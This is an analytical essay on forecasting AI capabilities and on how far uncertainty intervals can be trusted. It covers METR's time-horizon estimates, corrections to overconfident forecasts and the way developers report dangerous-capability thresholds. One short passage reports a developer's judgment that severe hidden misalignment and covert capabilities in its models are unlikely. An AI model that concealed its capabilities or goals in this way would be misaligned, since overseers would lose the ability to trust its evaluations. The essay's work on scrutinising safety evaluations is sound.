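Feedback alone is not enough. Economists in the survey also learn the outcomes, but a year or two later, when conditions may have changed. Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* describes follow-up research in which the finance chiefs learned "somewhat" from their misses but were even more overconfident than in the original study.

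The weather forecasters also had the easier task of giving 50% and 75% intervals, which depend on ordinary days. A 95% or 99% interval depends on rare events, and even a daily forecaster has only a few chances a year to learn about them. AI capability forecasters have neither the daily repetition nor the stable conditions.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Few records exist of intervals for AI capabilities. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks for mid-2022. Two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the median forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. Two misses out of four suggest overprecision, but four results are too few to measure it. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 7% to 93%.

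In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute later checked four of the tournament's questions about AI, three on benchmark scores and one on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the domain experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance by 2025, and the domain experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

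In a 2025 study of biological risk, the institute also asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but tests that spring suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached this level. Nobody can yet check the estimated fivefold increase in risk.

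The forecasts described earlier, of *Cybench* scores for 2025 and time horizons for 2026, also tended to be too low. These misses are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast AI was improving would have missed on several questions.

Extrapolation formulas have had mixed results too. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Govind Pimpale and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of extrapolating benchmark scores on 38 past models. They then predicted a model's general rating from its release date, and its score from that rating. They predicted that at the start of 2026, agents would solve 54% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with the best available elicitation. By then, a deliberately simple scaffold had reached about 74%, and the best published score was about 81%.

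The forecast for the best score was 6 points too high, while the one for simple scaffolds was about 20 points too low. The predicted gap between the two was 33 points, but the actual gap was about 7. Models had become much better at working without elaborate scaffolds, which the earlier results couldn't show. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out recent advances in using more computing power at test time.

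For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would do well on its dangerous capability tests. Their median dates ranged from about 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. Scoring these forecasts would require running the 2024 versions of the tests on later models, with the amount of elicitation the forecasters assumed.

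### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Public intervals for important measures of AI capability are rare, but Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave one on January 14, 2026. Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. A 60% interval like this should miss two times in five. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours.

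Cotra started the forecast from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised that figure slightly because recent progress might have been faster (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The calculations in the table came later. Each starts from 5 hours in January and assumes that a past trend continues.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
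|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Two of the three trends end above the 80th percentile. Cotra took the faster growth since 2024 seriously and concluded that the median, and especially the 80th percentile, should have been higher.

By March, Cotra considered the forecast "much too conservative". METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

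On a strict reading, the forecast should be judged on Time Horizon 1.0, the original task suite, which METR was using when Cotra made the forecast. METR released version 1.1 two weeks later, and Cotra used it for the reassessment in March. The change raised Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon only from 4 hours 48 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes, or 0.15 doublings, while the forecast's interval spans 1.4 doublings. But Opus 4.6 had already nearly exhausted version 1.1, so neither suite can reliably measure whether a later model's time horizon is 24 hours or 100.

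In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's January median and far below the March guess of more than 100 hours. Cotra's forecasts were for different tasks, so the result doesn't settle either one. But it suggests that the January interval may have been better than it looked in March, and that Cotra may have overcorrected after one surprising model.

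### Language models' own intervals

Evaluators who replace human judgment with a language model's may still get intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models answered with a range of powers of ten, and on average their 99% intervals contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time.

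Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals had 63% coverage, its 95% intervals 59%, and its 99% intervals 64%. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model considers only part of the range of answers that its knowledge supports. If it considers a share β of the total probability, then an interval with stated confidence c will have a coverage of

c × β.

With β = 0.65, this gives 58%, 62% and 64% for the three levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was roughly the same, but coverage this flat could have other explanations.

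Epstein and colleagues then corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They had 500 questions for calibration and another 500 for testing. For a calibration question with correct answer y and an interval from L to U, they computed

s = max(L − y, y − U).

This is how far the interval missed y, or a negative number if y was inside. They picked the value at the usual conformal rank and moved both ends of every new interval outward by that amount. If the value was 2, for example, an interval from 10⁵ to 10⁷ became 10³ to 10⁹.

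Coverage rose almost to the stated level for every model. The average interval score improved by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

The main experiment used small models that are now old, but the newer models tested in *QuantSightBench* were also overconfident. The correction worked on FermiEval because the calibration and test questions came from the same collection. Evaluators don't have that advantage when they forecast a new AI model's performance from that of older ones.

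### Widening intervals by the record

The simplest correction for human forecasters is to multiply the width of their intervals by a factor based on past misses. If errors follow a bell curve centered on the forecast, the factor is

z(stated coverage) / z(actual coverage),

where z(c) is the number of standard deviations on each side of the center that contains a share c of outcomes. For the finance chiefs, z(0.80) is 1.28 and z(0.36) is 0.47, so their intervals should have been about 2.7 times as wide. The stock market's history suggests nearly the same factor, since 42.2 points is 2.9 times their average width.

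The factor varies greatly with the circumstances, as the records already described show.

| Forecasts | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth 8 quarters ahead | 90% | 61% | 1.9 |
| Economists, growth 1 quarter ahead | 90% | 95% | 0.8 |
| Finance chiefs, calmer markets | 80% | 51% | 1.9 |
| Finance chiefs, more turbulent markets | 80% | 23% | 4.4 |
| Weather forecasters, first experiment | 75% | 73% | 1.0 |

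The economists' one-quarter intervals were already too wide, and applying their eight-quarter factor would make them nearly twice as wide. A factor for AI forecasts should therefore come from forecasts made equally far ahead, on similar questions. Nobody has enough of these yet. Two misses out of four 90% intervals would suggest a factor of 2.4, but with only four outcomes the right factor could be less than 1.

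It is also possible to adjust a whole distribution. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, did this with forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of economists. They replaced each cumulative probability p with a new value p′, using

log[(C − 1)p′/(1 − p′)] = γ × log[(C − 1)p/(1 − p)],

where C is the number of ranges on the survey form. A γ below 1 usually makes a forecast less confident, and a γ above 1 makes it more confident. Han and Budescu calculated the best γ for each forecast after seeing the outcome. Most forecasts of inflation and unemployment needed less confidence, but some needed far more.

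In one of their examples, an economist gave a 5% chance that inflation would be above the range where it ended up. The best γ for that forecast was 0.62, which raised the 5% to 26%. The chance of inflation at least two ranges below the outcome only fell from 15% to 13%. The formula leaves probabilities of 1/C unchanged rather than 50%, so with nine ranges it shifted this forecast upward as well as widening it. An evaluator who only wants to widen an interval should keep the median fixed. They would also have to estimate γ from earlier forecasts, since the best value for a new forecast can't be known before the outcome.

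### Pooling forecasters

Pooling adds width where forecasters disagree. If an evaluator averages several forecasters' probability distributions, the result has

variance = average of their variances + variance of their means.

In Giordani and Soderlind's data, averaging economists' distributions brought the intervals' coverage closer to the stated level. When intervals were based on the typical economist's uncertainty, the 80% intervals contained the outcome 68% of the time and the 90% intervals 81% of the time. With the average of all the economists' distributions, those figures were 84% and 90%.

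The method used to average forecasts affects the width of the combined interval. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval of 20% to 40% for a model's score, and another gives 50% to 70%. Averaging the endpoints gives 35% to 55%, which is no wider than either interval and leaves out most of each forecaster's range. If each forecast follows a bell curve, averaging the two distributions gives an 80% interval of about 23% to 67%.

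Pooling doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI, but both groups gave low probabilities to what happened. Pooling can also make forecasts worse. The economists' short-range intervals were already too wide, and Clements notes that the combined distribution would have exaggerated their uncertainty further.

### Training and question format

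Training has worked best on questions that resolve quickly. Moore and Swift (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied thousands of people who predicted world events over three years. The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and training reduced the gap. They gave probabilities for events with clear outcomes, so the results may not carry over to 95% intervals for a model's best possible performance. Han and Budescu say that training judges to be better calibrated is difficult and often impractical, though some attempts have succeeded.

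An easier approach is to change the question. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave the low and high ends of an interval separately than when they gave a single range. But the finance chiefs answered separate questions about the two ends, and their intervals still contained the outcome only 36% of the time. Asking people to spread probability over ranges has also reduced overprecision in experiments, yet the US economists use this format and remain overconfident when forecasting far ahead.

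One explanation comes from Soll and colleagues, who found that people allow reasonably well for the variation they expect in outcomes, but not for the chance that they have misjudged that variation. Cotra's interval may be an example, since it allowed for variation around a rule of thumb but not enough for the possibility that a different trend was correct.

An evaluator could ask forecasters to list the plausible trends, weight each one, and state the likely error around it. If Cotra had weighted the three trends in the table equally, with a standard deviation of half a doubling around each, the median would have been about 38 hours, and the 20th and 80th percentiles about 18 and 58 hours. This interval spans 1.7 doublings, compared with 1.4 for the original, and includes the faster trends. If the outcome were METR's 27 hours, the wider interval would have scored slightly worse, because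 both intervals contain 27 and the original is narrower. Evaluators would have to test the method on many questions to find out whether it improves forecasts.

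## How far METR's time-horizon intervals can be trusted

METR's time-horizon estimates, which Cotra tried to forecast, also have uncertainty intervals, and few intervals for frontier models are as well documented. METR has published its method, task-level results, analysis code and a log of corrections. It has also measured some models on two versions of its task suite, and outsiders have reanalyzed the data several times. Readers can therefore see which sources of error the intervals account for and check, to a limited extent, how often the intervals miss the true value.

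### From task times to an interval

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the length is 2 hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR mostly uses expert estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times.

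METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives each task a weight of 1/√(number of tasks in its family), so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

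METR computes the interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, allowing repeats, then redraws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values of h form the interval. This accounts for chance variation between attempts and for the choice of tasks. Because the method redraws whole families, it is a cluster bootstrap, and with this many families it is much more reliable than in Qiu's experiments.

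In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa says the error bars on time horizons have usually been a factor of about two in each direction. Kwa could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks.

### An upper end beyond the longest task

The intervals widen when the suite has too few tasks that are difficult for the model, as the table shows for three Claude models. TH1 is METR's original suite of 170 tasks, and TH1.1 is the suite of 228 tasks that replaced it in January 2026.

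| Model and suite | Time horizon | 95% interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TH1 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | ÷ 2.0 | × 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | ÷ 2.6 | × 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | ÷ 1.9 | × 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | ÷ 2.3 | × 5.5 |

TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1, and the extra tasks made Opus 4.5's interval much narrower. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide again, with an upper end of 66 hours. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so that upper end is an extrapolation to tasks more than twice as long as any METR tested.

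The data can't rule out such a high value because the suite had no tasks long enough to show where Opus 4.6 nearly always fails. The model's 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes and the 12-hour figure together imply a β of about 0.6. On that fitted curve, the model would still solve about 37% of 30-hour tasks.

A shallow curve also magnifies small errors in the success rate. Suppose Opus 4.6's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 62% instead of 50%. Its time horizon would be about 27 hours with β at 0.6, but only about 20 hours with β at 1. Estimating a success rate to within 12 points takes dozens of tasks, and the suite has only 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

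METR has been short of tasks near the models' limits before. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) notes that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that decided the results for most of that year. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) criticizes the intervals as egregiously wide, but a narrower interval for Opus 4.6 would have overstated the precision of the estimate, because the suite couldn't distinguish 10 hours from 40.

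In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its estimates, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. For models in that range, the notice is more informative than a 95% interval.

### Errors that the bootstrap repeats

The bootstrap resamples the tasks and attempts but keeps everything else the same, so an error in the curve or the task lengths affects every repetition. In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry examined several such errors in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

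| Source of error | Effect on the 50% time horizon of recent models | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and luck | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Mistake in fitting the curve | Up to 20% too high | No |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves | No |
| Public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them | Partly |
| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | No |

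The mistake was in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Until March 3, 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated time horizon was too high. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is the corrected one. The error affected both the earlier estimates and their intervals, and taking more bootstrap samples could not have revealed it.

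The shape of the curve causes a subtler problem. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Such a failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the software fits a flatter one. Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the results, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% time horizon almost doubled.

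Barry also tried other curves, some that allowed more failures on easy tasks and some with no fixed shape. To compare them, he left out one task family at a time and predicted the model's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. With that curve, Opus 4.6's time horizon was a little over 8 hours.

Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 34 are public, so models might have seen them in training. Leaving these tasks out changes most models' time horizons by 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine learning research problems in RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%.

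Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. If so, the interval already allows for it, because some bootstrap samples leave those tasks out. But if the model had seen the answers, the inflated scores would be in most of the samples, and the interval would not account for them.

Barry is least sure about noise in the task lengths. He estimates that 80% of individual human attempt times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, only 5 have measured human times. The longest listed lengths are probably too high on average, since an overestimate is more likely than an underestimate to end up at the top of the list. Models that solve these tasks get credit for more hours than they should.

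To estimate the size of this effect, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the time horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the time horizon the same and sometimes more than doubled it. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' time horizons by 10–15%.

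Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside the intervals. This is true of each change on its own, but several together move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to around the lower end of its interval. With only private tasks and a correction for noise, four different curves gave time horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Two of the four are just below the published lower end of about 5 hours 18 minutes. All of these changes lower the estimate, while most of the interval's width is above it.

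This complicates the argument for lower bounds, because the lower end of a time-horizon interval depends on converting successes into hours of human work, and the converted figure can be too high or too low.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend but not reverse direction. In the more detailed of their two versions, tasks of the same length could also differ in difficulty:

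log-odds of success = α − β × difficulty

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect.

Here α is the AI model's ability, f is the spline, and the two effects are random amounts for each family and task.

The spline was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

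Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on task families they had left out of the fitting. On all 12 measures, both versions had better average scores than a logistic curve with a shared slope. Much of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these models were outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincided, so the spline doesn't settle whether Opus 4.6's time horizon was 8 hours or 12.

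After rescaling, the ability scores α matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's estimates may therefore be good measures of how models rank in overall ability and how far apart they are, but misleading about the length of the tasks that some models can do half the time.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates METR's curves predict, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. METR's interval already accounts for this pattern, because the bootstrap redraws whole tasks.

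Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length matter more for the 80% time horizon, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. Moss (2026) distinguished two definitions of this horizon in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The "typical" 80% time horizon is the length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The "marginal" 80% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds in 80% of attempts, averaged over all tasks of that length.

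The marginal time horizon is shorter because hard tasks pull the average down more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a model solves the typical task of some length 80% of the time, and the log-odds of success vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 2. Its average success rate at that length is then about 70%.

Moss initially argued that METR reported something close to the typical figure and overstated 80% time horizons about tenfold. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the marginal figure, because they fit it to every attempt at every task of a given length. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's method measured the typical figure.

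The estimates still differ. For the newest model in the comparison, apparently Opus 4.5, the typical estimate was about 110 minutes, METR's was 42 and Moss's marginal estimate was 5. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which put the time horizons of recent AI models at about twice METR's figures. He suspected that Moss's estimates were low because they included tasks with estimated lengths, which add noise. Moss later wrote that estimates of 80% time horizons depend largely on priors. An 80% time horizon therefore warrants much less confidence than a 50% one.

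Errors in human completion times affect every time-horizon estimate, and they matter more when they are shared across tasks than when they are random. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, recalculated the time horizons treating completion times as uncertain. Random errors widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. A shared error as large as the typical difference between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

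The choice of whom to time could cause a shared error of this kind. METR's professionals are skilled, but Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If they took half as long on every task, every time horizon would halve. By contrast, counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raises time horizons by 28–47%, ErnestScribbler found. METR ignores these attempts, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Kwa adds that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise the estimated length of tasks with several successful attempts by about 25%. None of these choices is clearly wrong, so the "12 hours" figure depends partly on METR's conventions.

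### A steadier trend and an uncertain future

A shared error multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how quickly they double. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short, and recent models' time horizons would be too low compared with those of earlier models. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

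The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, barely inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

Even a precise estimate of past growth gives little indication of which curve future growth will follow. Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results, and all four described the past about equally well. The table shows when each curve would reach a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work, with 95% credible intervals in parentheses.

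| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating (leveling off) | Almost never | Almost never |

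The interval for a constant doubling time excludes the central estimates from both faster curves. Each interval assumes its own curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

One of METR's researchers replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives probably wouldn't fit the earlier models well. Moss refitted the curves to all the available data, and they still fitted about equally well, although none captured a visible bend in the trend around 2024. Anyone who uses METR's data to forecast needs to judge how much weight to give each of several curves.

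### Old intervals, new estimates

METR re-estimated 14 models when it released TH1.1, and reported that the new figures generally fell within the old intervals. It listed both figures for seven of them, in minutes:

| Model | TH1 estimate and 95% interval | TH1.1 estimate | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | Yes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | No |
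| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | Yes |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | Yes |

The six-out-of-seven result offers limited reassurance because the two suites are largely the same. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73, so 155 tasks are in both. It changed the definition or estimated length of 53 of those and left the other 102 unchanged. METR acknowledges that its intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks.

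A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters. If every task contributes equally and independently to the error, then

variance of the change / variance of the old estimate = (old tasks + new tasks − 2 × shared tasks) / new tasks,

where "new tasks" means all the tasks in the new suite. With 155 shared tasks this is (170 + 228 − 310)/228 = 0.39. The typical change is then only 0.62 standard errors, and about 99.8% of the new estimates should fall within the old 95% intervals. Counting the 53 altered tasks as completely new lowers this to about 97%. With no shared tasks, it would be about 86%.

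The suites are therefore nearly guaranteed to agree, even if the intervals are too narrow for an entirely new set of tasks. By this standard, one miss in seven is slightly worse than expected, though a single miss proves little. The direction of the changes is more informative, since both versions of GPT-4 moved down and all five newer models moved up. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different difficulty distribution, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

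The suites also share METR's conventions for human times, its logistic curve and, at the time, its regularization mistake, so comparing their results would not reveal an error common to both.

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and ran five models on the old tasks with both to test the effect. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. All five Inspect estimates were inside the Vivaria intervals. But when METR compared results task by task, GPT-4o and o3 had scored significantly higher with Vivaria. The intervals allow for a different choice of tasks, which makes them too wide to show the effect of changing software on the same tasks.

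The seven changes could also serve as past errors for conformal prediction. The largest was a factor of 2.4, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. By the ranking rule, an interval of that factor in both directions would contain the next re-estimate with probability 7/8. The interval is close to the bootstrap's usual factor of two, but the calculation assumes that the next change of suite will be like the last one. All seven errors came from a single change of suite, so they provide little evidence for that assumption.

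METR's next suite was a bigger change, with new, harder tasks on which the best public models reached the 27 hours mentioned earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used this suite and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The estimates for the period since 2024 had been 109 days with TH1 and 89 days with TH1.1. If the periods are comparable, the faster growth measured with TH1.1 may have been partly due to its tasks.

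The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 also looks too high given the new figures. It came out in February, perhaps seven to nine months before the models that reached 27 hours. Working backward from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a time horizon of about 5 to 7 hours for a leading model in February. That is near the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and close to the figures Barry got after correcting for noise.

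This comparison is fragile, because models don't follow the trend exactly and the new tasks may differ from the old ones in more than length. Running Opus 4.6 itself on the new tasks would be a much better check. But the comparison points in the same direction as most of Barry's corrections, which is a reason to give more weight to the lower half of the interval than to the long stretch above 12 hours.

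### What a strong test would need

METR would first have to define the population of tasks the interval applies to. It updated its suite without rigid selection criteria, and Kwa says the distribution the tasks come from isn't very well defined. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether a new suite fairly tests the old intervals or measures something else.

METR could then write down a rule for selecting tasks and have a separate team use it to build a second suite that shares no tasks with the first. The new tasks would need completion times from different people, and many would have to be too long for the models to solve reliably. METR would run the same models on both suites with the same scaffold, and publish its predictions before seeing the new results.

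Those predictions should be prediction intervals, which are wider than METR's current confidence intervals. If the second suite were the same size as the first, an interval that extends a factor of 2 in each direction would have to extend a factor of about 2.7. METR could score the predictions on a logarithmic scale and compare them with sealed forecasts from people who expect the corrections to be downward.

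Even this would be closer to one test than to 14, because every model would face the same new tasks. Suppose that the errors of different models on one suite have a correlation of 0.7. By the design-effect formula, 14 models would then provide about as much information as

14 / (1 + 13 × 0.7) = 1.4

independent ones. If the true coverage were 80% instead of 95%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no misses in 13 or 14 independent tests. METR can't build that many suites, so nobody will be able to establish the coverage of its intervals this way.

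Anyone with METR's public data could test part of the claim now by splitting the task families at random into two halves, computing time horizons and intervals from each half, and checking how often the two estimates differ by more than the intervals predict. Repeating this with many splits would show whether the bootstrap correctly accounts for the choice of tasks. It would not detect errors in the human times, since the same people and conventions produced the times in both halves. To check for those errors, METR could have new professionals redo a random sample of the long tasks, and record the failures as well as the successes.

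## What a threshold decision needs from a report

METR has published enough about its time horizons for outsiders to find errors that its intervals don't account for. AI companies usually publish less in their own safety reports, although decisions based on the evaluations in them can have large consequences. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests put it past a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). To judge a decision like this, a reader needs to know how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold and how much of that estimate comes from data.

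### Error bars and adjectives

More developers now put error bars on their charts of test scores, but the bars are often hard to interpret. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) found that most of them show one standard error on each side of the score, and many have no clear label. One-standard-error bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. If a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, the bar runs from 23% to 37%, while a 95% interval runs from 16% to 44%. The only 95% intervals Arawjo came across were METR's. Google DeepMind gave standard errors with the results of a mathematics system. Anthropic described one set of bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without naming a confidence level. Those bars appear to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, like the intervals in OpenAI's system cards that Messing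 criticized.

Developers often state their main conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two biological and chemical thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but that it couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Four arguments support the second claim, of which two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

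Readers can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 5% or 0.1%, or how the four arguments combine. A company that would add safeguards at a 2% risk needs to know whether the risk is above or below that level. Nobody can score the claim later either, because almost any outcome is compatible with it.

One reason for relying on judgment is that some of the tests have become too easy for the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated. In February, Anthropic had already relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and concluded that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted a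 missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that arrived after the model's release.

A small survey has the same problem as a small test on which a model scores zero. If 20 employees answer and all say no, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar employees who would say yes is 14%. Even that bound assumes the answers are independent, which is doubtful for colleagues who talk to each other.

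### What the standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts. Under the standard, developers should give uncertainty measures and the number of evaluation runs, describe how they elicited the model's performance, report results under other test conditions, and say which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. When interpreting the results, they should state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, predict near-term performance, and describe any notable disagreements.

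A report that did all this would be far better than one that gave only a score and an adjective, but a developer could still meet the request for uncertainty measures with a standard error based only on reruns. Elicitation and test conditions are separate items in the checklist, so the developer doesn't have to combine the uncertainty from them with sampling error into one range. The checklist also includes predictions, but not how accurate earlier predictions were.

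The Frontier Model Forum recommends several runs with varied prompts, an analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty, and enough statistical power in trials that simulate an attack. Its guidance describes emerging industry practice and doesn't set a minimum number of runs or participants.

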